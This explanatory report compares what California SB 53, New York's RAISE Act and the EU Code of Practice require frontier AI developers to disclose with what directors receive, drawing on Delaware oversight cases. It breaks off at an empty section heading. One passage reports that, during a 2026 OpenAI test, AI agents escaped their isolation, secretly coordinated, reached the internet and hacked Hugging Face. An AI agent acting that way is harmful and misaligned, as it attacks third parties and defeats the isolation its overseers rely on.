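# Board reports and mandatory disclosures on frontier AI risk: can one report serve directors and regulators?

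## Who is told about the risks of a frontier model, and why

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that develop them study the dangers each model could pose. A company's directors, public authorities, and the people who use the model or invest in its maker all have reason to learn the results. Until 2025, developers largely decided for themselves what to tell outsiders. California and the European Union now require reports on these risks, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. The same finding can therefore appear in both a board report, which is the risk information that management gives to directors, and one or more disclosures, which are the reports that a developer must publish or send to an authority. It is not yet settled whether one report can serve all these readers in practice,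 or what follows when a board report and a disclosure describe the same risk differently.

### Use inside the company before release

California and New York define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. California's act, SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, according to a guide to the European rules by the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025). A mid-sized model can thus fall under the European duties but not the American ones, though the newest models of the largest developers presumably exceed both thresholds.

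Developers use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, to test it, improve it and find out what it can do. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. It was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Under SB 53, this internal use comes before "deployment", which means making a model available to third parties for purposes other than mainly testing. So a company can use a model for weeks before the public report that accompanies its release is due.

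Those weeks can be dangerous. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers sometimes run their internal models with fewer safeguards than their public products have, and he gives an example. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk activity of this kind. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

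高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. His complaint was about the order in which people heard, since an authority that learns of an incident from a blog post finds out no earlier than the public and cannot ask questions first.

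### What a developer knows, and what it has to judge

The best-known evidence about a model's risks comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can and will do. CSET lists several kinds that the European rules call for, including benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), red teaming (testers try to make the model misbehave), and uplift studies (comparisons of how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help). A developer also has logs of incidents in real use and findings about its own security, especially how well it protects the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It also has objections from its staff, some of which never reach a formal document.

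This evidence is usually mixed. A test score can look reassuring while the engineer who ran the test argues that it was too easy. Somebody has to reach a verdict, usually about residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. If a model could help a criminal plan a cyberattack and a filter blocks most such requests, the residual risk depends on how often the filter fails, who would try to get past it and how much damage they could do if they succeeded. Nobody can simply look these up in a log, so two people can summarise the same evidence honestly and still disagree about the risk.

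Under the EU's Code of Practice, as CSET notes, developers themselves choose what level of risk counts as "acceptable". They must set this level in advance and in measurable terms, so that they cannot change it just before a release.

The laws also limit which risks count. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition.

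The European term, "systemic risk", is broader and sets no minimum number of casualties. It covers large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who follow the Code must always assess four such risks (weapons of the kinds just listed, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and must look for others that threaten public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model that is unusually good at manipulating voters would therefore concern the European authorities but might fall wholly outside the two state laws.

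### Directors and their dependence on management

A board of directors is a small group, usually chosen by the shareholders, that appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the company. Management, meaning the executives and the people under them, runs the company. Many directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so most of what they know about a model comes from management. This is awkward for frontier models because the executives who approve the board report may also be the ones who want to release the model.

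SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, to give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the concern. The act doesn't mention directors anywhere else. What else they learn depends on company law, the company's usual practices and how persistently they ask.

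Some AI developers have oversight bodies that ordinary companies lack. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business, and a safety committee has authority to hold back a release. These bodies may give safety more weight than ordinary shareholders would, but they depend on management for information, just as a board does. Trustees who elect directors but do not sit on the board may have even less direct access to test results.

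### What each reader has to decide

Directors decide whether to approve a release, pay for more tests or better security, or stop the project. To make that decision, they need to know how large the residual risk is, how sure anyone can be of it, what the alternatives would cost, and where the staff disagree. They need this information before the release. Even a careful report that arrives afterwards comes too late for that decision, though it may help with the next model.

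Regulators' job is to check whether the developer has kept to the law and to its own published promises, and to act if it has not. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework is a violation in itself. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The European Commission's powers go furthest. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

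The Commission may not be able to do all of this in practice. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect. A unit of that size surely cannot test every important model in depth. Despite the Commission's legal powers, the unit will have to rely on developers' documents for much of what it knows, as directors do.

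The public and investors cannot inspect a model or order changes to it, but they decide whether to trust the developer enough to use its products, work for it or invest in it. How much they can read about a model's risks depends on the jurisdiction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California, where developers must publish their transparency reports, with the EU, where disclosures go directly to regulators. CSET regretted the EU's choice because the Code requires developers to publish summaries only under limited conditions. People in the EU may well learn more about a model's risks from a report published under California law than from anything published under EU law.

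### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Developers wrote risk policies before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each policy set out which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature called such frameworks an industry best practice, but also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. CSET was harsher in July 2025, citing assessments in which almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept. It also cited a review in which fewer than half the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

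California first tried to require much more than reporting. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safety protocols in place before training began, and to undergo an independent audit every year. The successor bill dropped these demands and kept the duties to publish and report, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York also narrowed its bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's definitions closely, drops the ban, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million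 and $3 million.

Now that the shutdown duties and the audits are gone, both states rely mostly on what developers write about themselves, which is the main reason the accuracy of the reports matters so much. Illinois has since adopted a similar law, signed by its governor on 6 July 2026, that adds annual audits by independent third parties, as Carson (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

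California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers everyone who trains a frontier model and puts heavier duties on large frontier developers. These large developers publish some of their reports on their own websites and send confidential summaries about the risks of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

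New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has the same revenue threshold for large developers and the same mix of public and confidential reports. The confidential reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

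The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, while any that refuse, as Meta said it would, must show compliance in some other way. For models with systemic risk, signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, which began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

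### One report or several

The demands overlap enough to make a common document attractive. A developer could write one full internal report, a base report, and adapt it for each reader. Maheshwari and colleagues take a step toward this with a guide that offers a single standard for reports on internal use, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU together. The guide still reserves its indicators of insider threat mainly for confidential submission to regulators and keeps them out of the public summary. It names safety teams, regulators and auditors as its readers, but not directors. A report that satisfies all three authorities could still leave a board without the information on costs and alternatives that it needs for a decision.

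Directors and outside readers may learn different things about the same risk at the same time. A public report can leave out the details of a security weakness without harm, but this divergence is troubling when the conclusions differ. For example, the board might read that a safeguard is weak in the same week that a regulator reads it is adequate. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that relies on this excuse will have to explain what its management was telling the board.

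## What California, New York and the EU require developers to report

A large frontier developer in California must produce three recurring documents: a published plan for handling catastrophic risk, a published report on each new model, and a confidential summary about the models it uses internally. New York requires the same three documents and a registration. The EU's Code of Practice relies mainly on one much longer document, sent to the AI Office. The subjects overlap, but the EU requires so much more detail that a base report written to California's list would leave out most of what the AI Office must receive.

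### California's plan, release report and confidential summary

The central section of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to write a plan called a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside parties to assess risk, safeguards, cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, and the handling of critical safety incidents (the act's term for events such as a loss of control that injures someone). The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risks of that internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The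 remaining topics are technical standards, internal governance, and the rules for updating the framework, which the developer must review at least once a year.

Of these reporting duties, the governance topic comes closest to involving the board. But a developer could satisfy it by describing a committee of engineers, because the act does not require any particular body to approve the framework or read the assessments.

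The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

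Developers decide for themselves when a modification is "substantial", because their own frameworks set the criteria. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) illustrates how this can go wrong with a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. By March, the system's abilities may have changed considerably, although no single change looked important enough to report.

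The internal-use summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. It must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Read literally, this does not require a new assessment each quarter, so a developer whose framework provides for one assessment a year might have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters. The act also does not list what a summary must contain. Kwon and Casper point out that the duty covers only summaries, not test data, methods or incident logs, and that neither California nor New York has an independent means of checking the summaries.

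Few people will read these summaries. According to the text in AGORA, the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office's annual reports, which start in January 2027, cover only incidents.

The same assessment may nevertheless reach the public later. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, reads the transparency report as including assessments of internal use. The wording supports this, because the report must summarise assessments made under the framework, and the framework must cover internal use. Kwon and Casper stress that only external deployment triggers the public report. The two readings are compatible, because the report is not due until release but may then have to include the developer's conclusions from the internal period. A developer that tells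 the Office in March that internal use carries little risk could be publishing a summary of the same assessment in May, so the two statements should be consistent.

### What New York adds

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's provisions almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, in that California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no substantive difference, or may hint at a greater interest in actual practice. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California, but one written for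 California is less certain to satisfy New York.

In New York, a developer that wants to send its internal-use summary on a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to give notice. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. A summary written for a technical reader could therefore reach the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The provision of California's act that allows authorities to pass on incident reports and employees' reports does not mention internal-use summaries.

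New York, like California, exempts these summaries from public records requests, but its exemption mistakenly refers to assessments under section 1421, when the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to the summaries, but the office could remove the doubt by rule.

The disclosure statement is new. A large frontier developer must have a current one on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, which in practice may leave the list empty. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model's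 ownership changes. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

None of this concerns the risks of a model. Registration does give the authorities a way to find out who is subject to the law, which California lacks. Kwon and Casper observe, however, that it doesn't reveal which models those developers run internally. The Department divides the cost of administering the act among large developers in pro rata shares.

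New York's office can also write new rules, and this power may matter more in the long run. Rules suggested in the act would require developers to submit their frameworks, provide more information after an incident, and report their "sharing plans and protocols", a phrase the act does not explain. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions in California's act, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

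New York's act does not protect whistleblowers, and it lacks California's requirement that developers share employees' anonymous concerns with directors each quarter. It therefore does not require developers to give their boards any information about risk.

### The European Model Report

The European requirements are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories begin by writing a framework, much as developers do in the United States. In the European version, they must also justify their criteria for accepting a risk, estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and describe any influence that governments or other outsiders have on the decision to proceed. Once a model is on the market, they reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

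Developers then write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, its different versions, and the principles it is meant to follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). The report must also describe how people have used the model so far, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. The AI Office therefore learns something about internal use, though often only after that use has ended.

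Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its decision to go ahead, explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed. The developer must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It might write that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable as long as its filter blocks nearly all harmful requests and no outsider can retrain the model. It must also explain how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. A director who has to vote on a release would want to read all of this beforehand, but neither state law requires any developer to write it down.

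Under Measure 7.3, the developer must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also describe its elicitation, meaning the technical work testers did to bring out the model's full abilities. This matters because a low score may only show that the testers made little effort. Where possible, the developer compares the scores with human performance. It also estimates the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words, and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

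The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops the developer from picking flattering examples, and the samples let the AI Office see what a test was like. But five samples are far too few to measure how often something goes wrong. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, there is about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five random samples will all miss it. The AI Office can ask for more.

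Under Measure 7.3, the developer also describes each safeguard and its limitations, and names the kinds of attacker its security should withstand. For the next six months, it sets out how it intends to develop the model further, how its future models may differ, and what new safeguards it is considering. Companies would normally keep a forecast like this for their own directors.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the Code permitted that. Under Measure 7.5, it also reports changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

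Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report after release when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's acceptability has been materially weakened. This could happen because a condition named under Measure 7.2 has been met, the model has gained new tools, an incident or near miss has occurred, or better test methods have cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts under the Code as similarly safe to a model already assessed.

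The public sees little of this, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office can ask for more than the Model Report. Signatories must keep records of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and produce them on request, and these records could plausibly include papers that management gave the board before a release.

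The periodic disclosures compare as follows.

| Disclosure | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Required depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York) | Yearly review; any material change | Approach to ten topics | Public | Description; "in detail" in New York |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts; from large developers, also risk assessments, results and role of outside evaluators | Public | Summaries |
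| Internal-use summary (California, New York) | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary with no prescribed contents |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Before activity in the state; every two years; material changes | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Corporate details only |
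| Safety and Security Framework (EU Code) | Before a model goes on the market; reassessment at least every 12 months | Risk levels, acceptance criteria, forecasts, responsibilities | AI Office | High-level description with justified criteria |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Before a model goes on the market; material changes; at least every six months for the most capable models | Model, reasons for proceeding, evidence, safeguards, external reports, outlook | AI Office | Detailed justification, all relevant results, five or more samples per evaluation |
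| Public summaries (EU Code) | Only if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Assessment results and safeguards | Public | High-level description |

### Keeping to a plan and justifying a risk

The state laws hold a developer to its own framework without setting a minimum standard for what the framework must promise. Gluck notes that neither law prescribes particular tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A developer could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no current model comes near it, release whatever it likes and still comply, provided that it followed its framework and its public statements were not misleading. The main restraint may be that the framework is public, so critics could point out how lax it was. The laws may even discourage precision, since a specific promise is much easier to break than a vague one.

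The Code requires signatories to decide whether the risk is acceptable and to give their reasons. For each of the four risks they must always assess, they define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must explain why using these levels keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a margin in case tests missed something or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed until they reduce it, which can mean withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

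Suppose a model gives beginners real help with a dangerous virus, and the developer's filter stops 95% of attempts to get that help. In a transparency report, the developer could summarise its assessment, report that the model crossed a threshold and list the safeguards its framework prescribes. In a Model Report, it would also have to argue that the risk from the remaining 5% is tolerable and describe what would change that conclusion.

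The contrast has limits, because signatories still decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories could treat internal use as a safer setting that needs weaker safeguards. But the AI Office at least receives an argument it can examine and dispute, while the state offices may receive only a conclusion.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The states' definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than its casualty and damage thresholds suggest. It excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form without a foundation model, such as in a textbook. Developers and critics could disagree about whether this exclusion covers a model that collects scattered facts from a hundred scientific papers and turns them into usable instructions. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a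 model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, totaling $2 billion, would presumably not count.

Systemic risk has no such threshold, but under the Code it must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Signatories must consider examples ranging from major accidents to loss of privacy and concentration of power.

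Both definitions include cyberattacks, but a finding about them can fall under one and not the other. Suppose a test shows that a mediocre hacker using a model can break into a simulated hospital network in two days instead of a month. The Code treats this as a systemic risk because its category of cyber offence includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and their clause on expert help applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because a person directed the attack throughout the test, the finding does not concern a catastrophic risk as the laws are worded, even if a real attack could kill many patients. If the model also broke in when working alone, the state definition could apply, provided that the foreseeable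 harm was large enough.

The base report therefore needs to record how much a person steered the model in each test, which testers might otherwise leave out. Directors need to know about the hospital finding in either case, but a board report that covered only "catastrophic risks" in the legal sense could omit it even if no one meant to hide it.

### Whether EU duties reach purely internal use

If a company does not release a model, a risk from it can count under the state laws but not the European ones. Both state laws expressly cover internal use, though neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how heavily the company relies on the results.

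The AI Act has no equally clear provision on internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls its application to such use an open question. The uncertainty comes from two legal terms. The Act applies to companies that "put into service" an AI system, meaning a model together with the software, tools and permissions around it. This expressly includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU. General-purpose models, however, come under the Act when a company "places" them "on the market". A model that never leaves the company does not seem to be on any market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

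The best argument that the Act does cover models used inside a company rests on Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. A model needs tools and access to do useful work inside a company, so it will usually be part of such a system. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "market" to include a company's own business, which would erase most of the difference between "placed on the market" and "put into service". Kwon and Casper also think the recital would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

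But Recital 97 also provides that the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model that only helps its engineers write code fits that description. The counterargument is that a model that helps build the company's next commercial model is essential to its products, and this argument gets stronger as models do more of the development work. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, so a court may have to decide.

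Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, as do Kwon and Casper. They think it might cover a small model built to study how neural networks work, but not one that speeds up the development of commercial products. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo takes this to mean work done before any internal or external use, but admits the exact boundary is unclear.

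An American developer that gives its European staff access to an internal system is probably using it in the EU. If it limits access to California, the argument that this is "own use in the Union" is weak. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if European staff use the system's output, such as research results.

The dispute matters most for the time before release and for models that a company never releases. Pistillo writes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models are about two months ahead of public ones on average. For models used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly the developer's general framework, because the Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market. This is in tension with their reading of Recital 97. If internal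 use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due when that use begins. A developer with staff in Europe would be prudent to have most of the report ready by then, since it needs an assessment of internal use for California and New York anyway and will soon have to write the rest if it plans to release the model.

### The position in late 2026

Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many signatories will never have to write a Model Report, since the chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15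 companies would have models with systemic risk. The more than 180 signatories that Xinhua reported in July signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as 高 makes clear.

In August, the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers, which lets it check what they report. This adds to its powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. According to 高, it has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, so it may hear from staff about matters that a Model Report omits. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he considers misleading.

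In New York, preparers cannot rely on the statute alone, because the office in the Department of Financial Services can change what developers must file after public notice and comment. The law firm Davis Polk's alert *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) advised companies in the spring to watch closely for such rules. Anyone preparing for January 2027 should check the Department's current requirements before settling the form of the first internal-use summary.

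The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, about a week before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" of them. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relies on Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In April 2026, the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* noted that the administration wanted comprehensive federal legislation to replace differing state laws. Federal legislation would not necessarily reduce developers' obligations. Kwon and Casper discuss a September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would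 let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights.

Authorities in both states may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of state reporting, but only for critical safety incidents. Davis Polk found in the spring that no such standard existed. The acts contain no similar provision for frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. Developers will have to keep producing these even if a federal reporting system is created, unless Congress or a court displaces the state laws.

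## What directors must be told, and what they receive now

A developer can make every disclosure that California, New York and the EU require without showing any of them to its board. Directors' claim to information comes mainly from company law, which requires a board to try to stay informed about the company's central risks but largely lets it decide how. California adds a quarterly report of employees' concerns, and the EU's Code adds rules on who must oversee risk. Beyond that, what directors see depends on the company's policies and executives.

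### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what directors owe their companies. Directors there have a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a Delaware judge, Zurn (2026), describes two ways to breach it. Directors may completely fail to set up a system that reports risks to them, or they may have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. Mondaq (2021) quotes an earlier ruling that calls this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win.

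*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in June 2019, shows what a complete failure of board oversight can look like. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Before the outbreak, according to JD Supra, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for management to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2019) and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) emphasises that the court required the board to "try".

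The court held that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. By the same reasoning, sending California a quarterly summary does not show that a developer's directors oversee the risk. Directors need their own reporting system, even if it draws on the same evidence as the summary.

After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing shareholders alleged that the board had no system for reporting on airplane safety and had ignored a warning. The court allowed the case to proceed in 2021, as JD Supra reports. The shareholders had obtained internal documents, and the court inferred that any evidence in the directors' favour missing from them did not exist, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). A board that discusses safety carefully but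 keeps no record of the discussion is therefore in a weak position if shareholders sue. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and had to have a board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a chair who is not also the chief executive.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. This time Zurn dismissed the case, in August 2026, largely because the board had received so much information. The board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its new committee met at least 23 times in about two and a half years and received reports on staffing, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft, missing records and retaliation against staff. Directors were supposed to be told of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The shareholders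 described these reports over 95 pages of their complaint and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn answered that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

Directors read in some of the reports that Boeing employees had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 despite management's efforts. Zurn still saw no bad faith, because management was working on the problem and nothing in the reports showed that directors had to step in. A warning also has to resemble the harm that follows, so reports of stray debris did not count as warnings about a missing door plug.

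Zurn also separated business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to accept, but none to let the company knowingly break the law. The new state laws probably turn some safety problems from business risks into legal ones. For example, how directors respond to a model's poor result on a test related to cyberattacks may well count as a business judgment. But if management tells them the company skipped a test promised in its published framework, they have learned of a likely violation of SB 53, and ignoring it would be much harder to defend.

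This is a low minimum for a board that has to decide about a dangerous model. Regular reports could satisfy it without mentioning an alternative to release. The duty also protects the company, and shareholders enforce it by suing over the company's losses, so a harm that falls mostly on strangers may never lead to a case. Good reporting doesn't guarantee safety either. Workers had removed four bolts from the door plug and failed to replace them, and nobody had recorded the removal, so no report to the board could have mentioned it.

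### Employees' concerns every quarter

California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw (2026), sets the terms of SB 53's anonymous reporting channel. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must give officers and directors "the disclosures and responses" from the channel every quarter.

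Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes this as a duty to share summaries, but the statute does not use that word. The difference could matter a good deal if, for example, an engineer writes that a manager stopped a safety test halfway because the results looked bad. A summary might reduce this to "one concern about test procedures, now resolved". The statute's wording favours giving directors the engineer's own account. In a team of five, though, that account could reveal who wrote it, so the company would have to remove identifying details without making the concern sound less serious.

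The exception for an officer or director accused of wrongdoing removes the requirement that the company show that person the accusation, but it does not forbid the company from doing so. A developer that wants employees to trust the process would be wise to forbid it in its own rules.

Many concerns will never reach the board this way. California's rules cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A tester in London or a contractor hired to attack the model may know as much as a covered employee. Ordinary professional disagreement can also fall short of the standard. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may have no "specific and substantial danger" to report, but directors would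 want to know about that doubt before relying on the result.

If nobody uses the channel in a given quarter, the company has nothing to share, and directors cannot tell whether staff are satisfied or afraid to speak. Anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns could help directors find out, and the EU's Code lists such surveys among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

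### The board's role under the EU's Code

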